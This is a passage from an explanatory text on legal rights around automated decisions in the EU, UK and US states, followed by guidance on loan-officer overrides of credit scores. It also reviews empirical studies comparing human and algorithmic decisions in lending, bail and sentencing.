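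The Court held that the bureau must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that she scored 655 because she seemed to be using 80% of her available credit, and that she would have passed at 20%. She would see at once that the 80% figure was wrong.

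Explanations of this kind have a weakness because many changes could have altered the result, and the company chooses which to mention. If the lender tells her only that she would have passed with a higher income, that may be true, but she won't discover the missing credit limit. To help her contest the decision, an explanation has to include the data that counted most against her.

Bureaus often reply that their models are trade secrets, but the Court did not let them refuse access on that ground alone. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests case by case. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access.

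A company can be fined for failing to explain an automated decision even if the decision itself was permissible. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. The maximum fine for breaching these rights is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

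The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A UK lender can now normally automate a significant decision on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, whereas an EU lender must fit one of the three exceptions. As safeguards, the UK lender must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

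The ICO identifies two restrictions on this freedom. An organisation can base an automated decision on sensitive data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. It also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for which organisations may use data without weighing the effect on the individual.

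UK law now permits most automated decisions, so it relies more heavily on the appeal process to protect applicants. If a lender's appeal process is weak, a British applicant has few other ways to challenge the decision, whereas an EU applicant can also argue that the lender had no right to automate it.

### The EU's proposed changes

The EU may also make it easier to automate decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would rewrite Article 22. The main issue is when automation counts as "necessary" for a contract. A regulator can currently object that automation wasn't necessary because a person could have made the decision. Under the proposal, regulators could no longer object on that ground.

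The argument for this change is that a person could make almost any decision given enough time, so under a strict reading the contract exception would almost never apply. The Commission presented the change as a matter of legal certainty. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change. Its *Assessment of the first draft* warns that organisations could justify automated decisions more easily wherever there is a contract.

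Both sides have a point. A lender that offers instant online loans would gain a firmer legal basis for refusing people automatically, but those people could still ask for human intervention and contest the refusal, because the Commission left that part of Article 22 as it was. The change would allow more decisions in which a person becomes involved only after the refusal.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal. The Council's first compromise text, from February 2026, dropped the change to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise dated 21 May, addresses the issue again in a recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read a law. The recital restates the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but adds that an organisation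 may automate a decision even though a person could also make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive.

EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers the provisions on pseudonymised data, excessive access requests and data breach reporting, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers many of the same changes. A company that plans to rely on the contract exception in Article 22 should check the agreed text, Council document 14756/26, because neither an early deletion nor a recital from May is a safe guide to the final position.

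Article 22 applies as it stands until Parliament and the Council agree on a new text and it takes effect, which isn't imminent. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that negotiations can't start until Parliament has its own position, and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February.

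### EU rules for decisions that people make with a system's help

If the underwriter properly reviews the applicant who scored 672 and still refuses her, Article 22 no longer protects her against the lender, even if the score heavily influenced his decision. Two newer EU laws cover some of the decisions that fall into this gap.

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Software that only detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, and ordinary content moderation and social media feeds aren't on the list.

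Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can understand their limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as lenders, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties overlap with the ICO's criteria, but the ICO's test is for whether a particular decision is solely automated. Articles 14 and 26 require an organisation to be able to supervise the system as a whole, and generally don't require a person to review each decision. A lender could therefore comply with them and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR.

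Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant whom the underwriter refused could use this right, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. However, it doesn't entitle her to a second decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

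Lenders have more time to prepare than they expected. A separate part of the EU's Omnibus package, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law, postponed the AI Act's duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring software, to 2 December 2027. The starting date for the right in Article 86 is less clear because the article is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, although the right depends on a system counting as high-risk.

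The Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app. A platform must explain decisions that an automated system made or supported. It must give written reasons when it restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account or refuses to pay for work. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

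The directive requires a human to make the most serious decisions, namely whether to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform also needs enough competent staff to oversee its systems, with the authority to override them and protection against dismissal for doing so. Without this protection, an employee with the formal power to overrule the system may be afraid to use it, a problem the GDPR doesn't address.

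EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers and platforms will need to check the national version, because a directive sets the result that countries must achieve but leaves the detailed rules to them.

### Human review in Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. Federal law requires notices and dispute procedures for credit decisions, and some states are adding broader rules.

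Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, provides for human review where that is "commercially reasonable". The state's 2024 AI act had instead required an appeal to allow for human review if this was "technically feasible". Lenders would have had few grounds for refusing review under the 2024 test, since almost any lender can have an employee look at a file, but the new test makes the cost of doing so relevant.

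How much this weakens the right depends on whose costs and benefits count. In the earlier break-even example, a $15 review lost money if underwriters approved only one in 20 of the rejected applicants they reviewed, so a lender might argue that such reviews are not commercially reasonable. The applicant could answer that a review can be reasonable without making a profit, and that $15 is small compared with the harm of a wrongful refusal. Colorado's attempts to regulate AI have also faced a court challenge, so companies should check the law's status before relying on the 2027 date.

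Regulations under California's consumer privacy law cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses must notify people before using such technology, explain on request how it worked in their case, and generally let them opt out. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

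As in Europe, a business can avoid these duties through real human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to the ICO's test, so a company operating in both places could train its reviewers to a single standard.

A business that does automate the decision doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must consider the information the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. Narrower exceptions cover some hiring, admissions and work-allocation systems, if the systems work as intended and don't discriminate unlawfully.

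An appeal usually costs a business less than an opt-out, because the business doesn't have to run a second, manual process for everyone who distrusts the software. Consumers who get only an appeal can't avoid the system beforehand. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on why they object. Someone whose file contains an error may do better with an appeal, because the reviewer will see both the score and the correction, but an appeal doesn't help someone who doesn't want a machine to assess them at all.

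Lenders may escape the California rules because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. This exemption covers much of the data that banks use in lending. A designer therefore has to check which organisations and data a law covers before studying the rights it creates.

### The main rules compared

| Law | Trigger | Right or duty | Main exceptions and limits | Date | Enforcer |
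|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | No such decision unless an exception applies; then human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a way to contest | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent; stricter for sensitive data | Since 25 May 2018 | National data protection authorities and courts |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Automation generally allowed; restrictions on sensitive data and recognised legitimate interests | Since 5 February 2026 | ICO and courts |
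| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk AI system | A design that permits oversight; competent staff with authority to oversee it | No general duty to review each decision | 2 December 2027 for standalone systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant, harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Only where other EU law gives no such right; no right to a new decision | Less clear than for Articles 14 and 26 | National authorities and courts |
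| Platform Work Directive | A decision about a platform worker that a system takes or supports | An explanation and human review; a person must decide on suspending or closing accounts | Covers platform work only | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | National authorities, including data protection authorities |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An automated system's use in a consequential decision | Human review | Only where "commercially reasonable" | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
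| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a person in a significant decision | Notice, an explanation on request and an opt-out | No opt-out if the business offers a qualifying human appeal; much financial data exempt | 1 January 2027 for existing uses | California Privacy Protection Agency and state attorney general |

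## Designing overrides for loan officers

Lenders have let staff overrule credit scores for decades. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued *Credit Scoring Models*, a bulletin for banks and examiners. It distinguished the main kinds of override and explained how to measure them. The OCC withdrew the bulletin in April 2026, but its definitions are still a practical starting point for designers.

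### High-side and low-side overrides

The OCC recommended calculating separate rates for high-side and low-side overrides. The high-side rate is the share of applicants scoring above the cutoff who were refused, and the low-side rate is the share of those scoring below it who were approved.

Separate override rates for applicants who pass and fail the scorecard matter most when few fail. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 applicants pass, and underwriters accept 200 of the 1,000 who fail. Those 200 people are only 2% of all applicants, but the low-side override rate is 20% because it divides them by the 1,000 the scorecard would turn away.

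It is less obvious what counts as an override when a lender refers a band of scores to an underwriter, such as 190 to 210 in the OCC's example. Banks commonly counted only refusals above the band and approvals below it as overrides, which left out the applicants on whom underwriters used the most judgement. The OCC called this inappropriate and wanted banks to measure overrides from the top of the band.

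In the earlier loan example, where scores from 660 up to 700 go to an underwriter, every approval in that band would then count as a low-side override. The lender could follow those accounts to find out whether the underwriter chooses well. The lender's low-side override rate would look high even if the band were working as planned, so it would make sense to also report the band separately.

### Recording who overrode a score and why

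The OCC sorted overrides by the reason for them. A policy override applies a special rule that management has set for certain applications, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy. An informational override relies on something the model doesn't take into account, such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank or ability to offer collateral. An intuitive override relies on a "gut feeling".

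The applicant with the unreported credit limit would get an informational override. An underwriter who approves an applicant because she seemed honest is making an intuitive override. The research on experts and formulas gives little reason to trust intuitive overrides, but a lender can test the ones its underwriters make if they record their reasons.

Lenders use reason codes to record why loan officers override a score. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* advises lenders to assign a code to every override and to avoid vague ones such as "general" or "miscellaneous". Specific codes can help a lender find a fix. For example, if underwriters keep entering "credit limit missing from bureau report", the lender could add a question to the application form.

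Lenders also decide who may approve an override. A lender might let underwriters accept applicants who score up to 20 points below the cutoff and have new documents, but require a senior credit officer's approval for anyone who scores lower. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) collects the views of bankers, academics and campaigners on such rules. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of nonprofit groups, argued for limiting the authority to a few senior staff, because the more people who can override, the more likely they are to treat similar applicants differently. The drawback is that an underwriter who has spoken to the applicant must then persuade a senior colleague who hasn't.

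### Second reviews

A low-side override can happen only if someone reviews an application after it fails on score. Some mortgage lenders therefore run second-review programmes, in which staff re-examine these applications without waiting for the applicant to challenge the refusal. Michael LaCour-Little, then at Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, explained in the San Francisco Fed's collection that reviewers look for compensating factors the score doesn't capture and judge whether they outweigh the low score. For example, an applicant with almost no credit history might have paid her rent and utility bills on time for years.

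Fifth Third Bank held a weekly second review of all the mortgages it had denied to minority applicants. The reviewers came from the mortgage business and the compliance and community affairs departments. The bank reported that its denial rate for Black applicants in its home market was 25% below the overall rate for lenders there. But it also credited its sales targets, training and audits, so the figure doesn't show how much the second reviews contributed.

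Stein thought that many second-review programmes existed mainly on paper and just confirmed the original refusal. A lender can check whether its own programme does this by counting the refusals its reviewers reverse and recording the reasons.

Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, argued in the same collection that "override" is the wrong word for mortgages. Lenders, he wrote, sort applications into Yes, No and Maybe, and the score is meant to find the Maybes that need a person's judgement. A model is better at weighing common trade-offs, such as a high debt level against a clean payment record, but a person needs to judge unusual facts, such as missed payments during an illness the applicant has since recovered from.

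### Why supervisors worry about frequent overrides

If underwriters often approve applicants who score below the cutoff, the bank takes on more risk than its managers intended. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cutoff. According to the San Francisco Fed, frequent overrides suggest that the scoring system does not fit the lender's credit policies or objectives.

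A high override rate may come from a flaw in the model. LaCour-Little observed that overrides are most common when a score omits important risk factors, in which case the lender may need to rebuild it. Or the model may be sound, but the cutoff may not suit managers' goals. If they want more small-business customers, for example, underwriters may be approving them one exception at a time when managers could lower the cutoff instead. FICO adds that an underwriter who overrides often may not understand how scores work. A high rate is a reason to investigate, but managers need the reason codes to find out which of these problems they have.

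Overrides also make the model harder to test. Suppose it predicts that 6% of applicants just above the cutoff will default, and underwriters correctly refuse the riskiest of them. The remaining borrowers may default at only 4%. A manager who didn't know about the refusals would conclude that the model was too pessimistic and might lower the cutoff by mistake. The OCC recommended keeping a log of events that affect lending, so that analysts can tell a change in strategy from a change in how well the model works.

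The OCC set no general limit on overrides. It told banks to choose their own maximum and accepted that a reasonable level depends on the product, on whether the bank uses the score to make the decision or only as advice, and on whether the bank has recently switched to scoring. But bankers heard that OCC examiners looked for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%. BankersOnline, a compliance website, confirmed that this was the "word on the street", but warned that the number did not appear in the examination procedures.

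### How overrides can lead to unlawful discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, national origin, religion, marital status and several other characteristics. The Fair Housing Act adds protections for home loans. If a score alone determines who gets credit, two applicants with different scores are not "similarly situated", in the OCC's words, and the lender is allowed to treat them differently. Once staff can override the score, they might treat similar applicants differently because of race or another prohibited ground, which lawyers call disparate treatment.

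Disparities in overrides can begin when underwriters help some applicants more than others. An underwriter might phone one applicant to ask for a bank statement and refuse another without calling. The first applicant then qualifies for an informational override, and her file contains a good reason for it. Nothing in the second applicant's file shows that he could have supplied the same document.

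The OCC's examiners compared applicants with similar scores. Below the cutoff, they might check whether Black applicants whom the bank had refused were as well qualified as white applicants whom it had approved through overrides. Above the cutoff, they could compare minority applicants whom underwriters had refused with white applicants whom underwriters had approved.

Suppose 400 white and 200 Black applicants score just below the cutoff, and underwriters approve 40 of the white applicants and eight of the Black applicants. The low-side override rates are 10% and 4%. At the white rate, underwriters would have approved 20 Black applicants. An examiner can use this gap to decide which files to read, but the gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because the 40 white applicants may have had more savings or collateral.

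Dan Immergluck, an academic contributor to the San Francisco Fed's collection, cited the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender had favoured non-minority applicants when it overrode scores. He also warned that lenders could leave decisions about exceptions to mortgage brokers. A lender's own override rate would then be low, even if brokers were making exceptions unfairly before applications reached the lender.

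Banning overrides could hurt some of the people these laws protect. Longhofer cited research suggesting that lower-income and minority households are more likely to have unusual circumstances that a scoring model can't account for. A safer approach is to write down the permitted reasons for overrides, offer every applicant the same help in documenting them, and compare the results across groups.

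### What replaced the guidance in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, rescinds the OCC's general model guidance from 2011 and the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including the appendix with the advice on overrides.

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It creates no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, although the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

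The 1997 formulas and the advice to count approvals within a band are therefore no longer current OCC guidance. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applies after the agencies withdraw a bulletin, so a bank still needs to know whether its overrides treat similar applicants alike. It also has a commercial reason to find out whether those overrides work.

### Checking whether overrides work

Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applicants, of whom 6,000 pass the cutoff and 4,000 fail. Underwriters refuse 300 of those who pass and accept 200 of those who fail. The high-side override rate is 300/6,000 and the low-side override rate is 200/4,000, so each is 5%.

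The lender then has to wait, because according to the OCC it can take 18 to 24 months to tell how creditworthy new borrowers are. After two years, 24 of the 200 low-side borrowers (12%) have defaulted, compared with the 20 (10%) that their scores predicted.

The underwriters accepted these applicants because they thought the applicants were safer than their scores suggested. If they were right, fewer than 10% should have defaulted. The four extra defaults could easily be bad luck, since a group of 200 with a true default rate of 10% would produce 24 or more defaults about one time in five. The lender can't conclude that its underwriters choose worse than the score, but it has no evidence that they choose better. It lost $12,000 on the 200 loans, using the break-even rule's figures of $300 earned on a good loan and $2,700 lost on a default.

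FICO suggests a stricter benchmark, under which low-side overrides should perform no worse than accounts just above the cutoff. If 8% of those accounts default, the lender should expect no more than 16 defaults among the 200 overrides. With the same 8% risk, 24 or more would default only about 3% of the time, so the overrides probably failed this benchmark. The benchmark is harder to meet when underwriters have already refused the riskiest applicants just above the cutoff.

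Reason codes can show which overrides caused the losses. Suppose the 200 loans divide as follows, and the scores had predicted a 10% default rate in each group:

| Recorded reason | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documents, such as proof of savings | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Management policy, such as keeping existing customers | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Underwriter's general impression | 70 | 14 | 20% |

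The lender could stop approving people on general impressions and keep accepting new documents. Without the 70 impression-based loans, the default rate would have been 7.7%. The groups are small, and the four defaults among the document-based loans, where the scores predicted eight, might be luck. The lender should therefore watch another year's loans before allowing more document-based overrides. The OCC advised phasing out overrides that had not proved effective.

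None of this works for the 300 high-side refusals, because those applicants never got loans. Suppose their scores predict that 5% would default and the underwriters expect 15%. Lending to all 300 would earn $45,000 if the scores are right and lose $45,000 if the underwriters are right, but the lender can't tell from its records which is right. Underwriters therefore have a reason to be too cautious, since each bad approval eventually shows up as a default, while an underwriter could refuse good customers for years without seeing a single mistake.

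When a lender has many high-side overrides, FICO suggests approving a small portion of them and tracking how the loans perform. The lender could lend to 60 of the 300, chosen at random. About three would default if the scores are right and about nine if the underwriters are right. Even in the second case, the test would cost only about $9,000. The FDIC's objection to the cost of such tests is weaker here because these applicants passed the cutoff.

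The choice has to be random, because underwriters asked to pick the 60 would probably pick the ones they doubted least. The lender should first remove cases it cannot approve, such as proven fraud. A result in the middle, such as six defaults, would be inconclusive, and the lender would need to approve more cases.

### Experiments with human discretion in lending

Tracking shows how overridden accounts performed, but not how the lender would have done with less staff discretion. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) examines this through an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that scores each of their customers from 0 to 100 on its chance of paying on time and recommends a credit line.

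The researchers added a slider to the platform. It started at the recommended credit line, and a supplier could move it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive". On 30 November 2018 Credit2B released the slider to a randomly chosen half of the suppliers and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other half still saw only the recommendation.

Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommended lines but didn't lend more overall. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, late payments in their portfolios fell 13% more than in the control group's.

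The benefit came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little data. For publicly traded companies and private companies with social media accounts, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to late payments. This suggests that suppliers had information about obscure customers that the model lacked. Suppliers had written comments about 18% of the borrowers for whom they departed furthest from the model, compared with 6% of the others. One comment recorded a customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

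The slider worked less well where many suppliers sold to the same customer. Late payments rose compared with the control group, although this estimate was only weakly significant. Sales orders grew 68% more for suppliers with the slider. Costello and colleagues think suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. But the order figures cover each supplier's whole business, so the extra sales can't be attributed to the riskier credit.

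The experiment measured whether customers were late on payments the following month, which is much less serious than never paying. It was also short, the researchers did not register their choice of subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer its use from how much each supplier lent. A lender that copies the design should store every adjustment with a reason code, or it won't be able to tell informed changes from guesses.

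*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomised experiment at a large car lender. Loans that an algorithm underwrote earned 10.2% more profit than loans from the human underwriting process, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. The profit figure is partly an estimate because it includes forecasts for loans that had not yet ended.

In this experiment, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, people did much worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly steady. This raises doubts about the common design in which software handles the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to a person.

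The gap was also larger around approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter may get credit for approving a loan, while the lender bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite earlier research in which loan officers had incentives to manipulate applicants' data to get loans approved.

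### Newer studies, and why the results differ

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to a set of slides on the research, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the company relied on loan officers alone from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have decided after seeing the AI's recommendation.

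Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, meaning facts that are hard to record in a database. *Discussion*, a set of slides responding to the paper, gives examples from officers' written comments, including a borrower's business prospects, family support and explanations for a lawsuit. Officers added less profit when their interests conflicted with the company's. The company used its three methods in different years, so differences in their results could partly reflect changes in the economy.

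In another field experiment, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Tian Lu, who worked on *The Power of Disagreement*, described the experiment in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The result supports asking officers to think before they agree, which is different from asking them to override more often.

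Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they compared different things. Costello and colleagues studied people who already had a model's recommendation and gave them more room to adjust it. The car loan experiment compared an algorithm with a human underwriting process, so it doesn't show whether underwriters could have improved the algorithm's results by changing a few of its decisions.

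The information people had also differed between the studies. A supplier may deal with the same customer every week, visit its premises and see its future orders. A car loan underwriter probably knows little beyond the application and credit report, which an algorithm can also use. Even in the slider experiment, discretion stopped helping once the model had enough public information about a borrower.

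Incentives seem to have skewed decisions in three of the studies. The car lender's underwriters did worse where their interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, the Chinese loan officers added less value under similar conditions, and suppliers accepted later payment from customers they were competing for. A lender that pays its officers for each loan they approve should therefore be wary of letting them make low-side overrides. It could have the officer who knows the applicant supply the evidence and give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on it.

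## Checking whether officials' overrides improve decisions

A court can't release dangerous-looking defendants at random to find out whether its judges choose well, and a child protection agency can't ignore a random share of alarming reports, although a lender can test its underwriters' decisions by lending to a random few of the applicants they refused. Researchers who study officials' overrides therefore need other ways to work out what would have happened if the officials had decided differently.

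### Judging an override without seeing the outcome

One response to the selective labels problem in bail cases is to assume that all jailed defendants would have behaved well if released, or that all would have behaved badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried both assumptions on 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. None of the judges did worse than the algorithm under one assumption, and 98% did under the other, so this approach can't show whether the judges did better or worse than the algorithm.

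Their main method starts by comparing the misconduct rate among the people each judge releases with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, lowest scores first. The share has to be the same because a strict judge would normally see less misconduct among the people she releases than a lenient judge, even if she is no better at spotting risk. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she wants to jail more people, but ranks defendants as it does, the two rates will match. If she is better at picking out risky people, hers will be lower.

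To estimate the algorithm's rate, the researchers rely on judges getting cases roughly at random within a shift, so all judges see a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so their records show how nearly all low-scoring defendants behave. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, draw a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

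Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them (16%) miss court or commit a new offence. The algorithm would have released the 800 with the lowest scores, including some whom the judge jailed. When judges release 80% of defendants with scores that low, 15% of those released commit misconduct, and when judges release 90%, the rate is 14.5%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, so the algorithm's choices would have led to about 112 cases of misconduct, 16 fewer than the judge's.

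The last stretch of the line is the least reliable. If the few defendants whom even lenient judges jail are unusually dangerous, the line will end too low and make the algorithm look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues checked this by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then making best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main estimate.

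Researchers also have to know what officials are trying to achieve. A sentencing judge may give a high-risk defendant a lighter sentence because he is 18, and researchers who count only new crimes will record this as a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts. The problem is less serious for bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

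### Bail judges who depart from a risk score

The bail study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's software rated each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new-arrest risk, about 16% of cases. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

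Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, but the rate depended heavily on what the software recommended. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing. (Defendants who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay their bail count as jailed.)

On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. That is about 300 extra offences a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better.

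Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Random release would produce the misconduct rate of all defendants, estimated at 14.7%. Among the 83% of defendants whom judges released, the rate was 15.9%. These figures imply that the people judges detained would have had a rate of only about 9% if released. The comparison with random release is surprising, but it is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, because the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point and an error of 1.2 points would remove the difference.

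The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not use. To show this, the researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the algorithm's data alone. Its predictions reflect how judges usually treat those data, without anything else they noticed. The better judges made better decisions than this model, so the extra information was helping them. The others did worse than the model and would have done better to ignore the extra information.

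The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to risk, and too little to warnings from court staff that a defendant might be a threat. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which police had arrested the defendant for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in later cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. When the researchers asked judges what mattered in setting bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

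A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them from their backgrounds. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges did well, although former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Past results were more useful. A judge whose misconduct rate was one percentage point higher than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases had a rate that was, on average, 0.69 points higher in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are noisy even with about 600 cases each, so a court could easily misclassify some judges.

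This study shows that most of the judges would have done better if they had followed the score more closely. Because all of them saw the score, the study doesn't show how they would have done without it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The system recommended an alternative to prison or jail for defendants who scored below a cutoff. Defendants just below and just above the cutoff were otherwise much alike, so the difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail and received sentences about 23% shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people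 the system recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed for defendants who were eligible for scoring and those who weren't. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but total incarceration stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

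Age is much of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so they score high, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began receiving the scores, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

These overrides aren't clearly errors. A judge who knows that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but considers him less to blame than a 40-year-old man has not made a prediction error. The legislature may have wanted something else, but that would be a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing, which a better algorithm can't resolve.

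Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, though there was no detectable increase statewide.

These numbers come from the 2019 working paper. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac still found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, sentences would have been shorter and incarceration lower, with slightly more reoffending. For the simulation, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges imprisoned them because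 of something the score left out.

### Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial risk score that dozens of US jurisdictions use. It rates defendants from their age and eight facts about their criminal history, and each jurisdiction sets its own rules for turning the ratings into a recommendation on release and bail. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported the first randomised trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The court received the PSA only in a randomly chosen subset of cases.

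The Wisconsin trial covered 1,891 cases, and the court's decision agreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of the cases where a PSA was provided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that providing the PSA did not significantly change how often the court wrongly released or wrongly restricted a defendant. A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the court did without it, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it. Replacing human judgement with the PSA would therefore probably have made decisions worse in Wisconsin, the opposite of the finding for most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. But Grimon and Mills point out in *Better Together?* (2026) that the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge.

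A second, much larger trial took place in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcomes of 9,855 cases, counting each person's first arrest. Percentages of cases below are shares of everyone in the same arm of the trial, and new arrests are those within two years.

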